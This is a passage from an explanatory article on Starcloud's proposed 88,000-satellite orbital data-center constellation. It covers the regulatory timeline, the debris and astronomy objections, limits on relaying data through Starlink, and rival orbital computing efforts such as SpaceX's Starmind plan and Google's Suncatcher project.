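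SpaceX waited just under ten months for a decision, counting from February 4, the date on the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). If Starcloud waited as long, it would get a decision around New Year, though one case is a poor guide. Starcloud-2 will need permission to use its radio, but a single satellite shouldn't have to wait for a ruling on the other 88,000.

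The best objections to the application concern everyone else who uses the same orbits. In its *SWF Filing* (2026), Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, pointed out that limits written for single satellites allow a large total risk when there are many of them. A collision risk of one in 1,000 per satellite means 88 expected collisions among 88,000. If 99% of the satellites leave orbit properly at the end of their lives, 880 do not, and at 600 to 850 kilometers a dead satellite can stay up for decades or longer. Starcloud can aim to do better than these limits. It has also promised to check new satellites in lower orbits, where faulty ones soon fall back.

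The foundation wants the FCC to approve the system in phases, each following a demonstration. It also asked the agency to deny or defer Starcloud's requests for waivers, including one from the deployment deadlines, which normally require half of a constellation within six years. At 100 satellites a week, Starcloud would launch about 31,000 of the required 44,000 in that time. SpaceX received much looser terms, with one satellite due by November 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

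Astronomers have also objected, and the American Astronomical Society filed comments on Starcloud's application in April (AAS 2026). In the SpaceX decision, the FCC said effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction, and it will probably take the same view of Starcloud. But Starcloud had experience with only one satellite when it applied, while SpaceX had years of experience with thousands.

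The data network is another obstacle. ISS Tracker's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*, a repost of a SpaceNews article, says Starcloud would send most of its traffic through Starlink and planned networks from Amazon and Blue Origin. If all 88,000 satellites each used one 25-gigabit laser at full rate and relied on Starlink's roughly 10,000 satellites, each Starlink satellite would receive 220 gigabits per second from Starcloud alone. That exceeds the capacity of any one of a V2 Mini's three main lasers. Starcloud-2 will use too little of the network to test this.

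### Other computers in orbit

Starcloud-2 will not be the first satellite to sell computing or to run AI in orbit. The ten Kepler satellites launched in January 2026 each carry four small Nvidia computers, called Jetson Orins. Each Jetson Orin draws up to 60 watts, so the four together use about a quarter as much power as one B200. Axiom Space, which is building a commercial space station, sent up its first two data-center nodes on the same launch.

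China started earlier, in May 2025, when the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched 12 satellites linked by laser, the first of a planned 2,800. Together the 12 reportedly perform about 5 quadrillion operations a second, close to what a single B200 does with 8-bit numbers. They have shown that several satellites can share work, which Starcloud has not tried.

Starcloud's satellites are poor at training large models because the links between them carry too little data. Researchers on Google's Suncatcher project propose flying satellites within a few hundred meters of each other, where short laser links can carry far more data than a relay through Starlink. Google and Planet Labs plan to test two prototypes in 2027. Engineers should learn more from them than from Starcloud-2 about joining satellites into one computer, but less about cooling powerful chips.

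SpaceX's Starmind plan is the closest to Starcloud's, but much larger. In March, Elon Musk outlined an initial satellite with 100 kilowatts for its AI processors. According to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026), the satellites would be 70 to 75 meters long. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they would carry the Kyber Galaxy computer, which fits 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors into a third of the usual space, and that the first launch is planned for 2027. In the press release announcing the computer (NVIDIA, 2026), Musk called space "the most economically compelling place to put compute", but said the plan depends on full reuse of Starship.

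None of these projects appears to have kept several kilowatts of data-center GPUs running in orbit for months. Starcloud-2 could do that first, with outside customers using the machines, and its temperature and power records would help anyone designing a larger satellite. The opportunity may be short, because SpaceX could fly a Kyber Galaxy in 2027. Running all 72 of its GPUs would test cooling on a scale much closer to Starcloud-3's than Starcloud-2 can.

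Kyber Galaxy also changes which of Starcloud's lessons will matter. Nvidia intends it as a reference design for other companies, and Faisal describes it as radiation-tolerant, free of cables and made from materials that release little vapor. It weighs more than all of Starcloud-2 but might fit on a Starcloud-3. If Starcloud can buy such a computer, its work on adapting the B200 and H100s for launch will matter less. Starcloud would still need a light radiator, a light solar array and paying customers.
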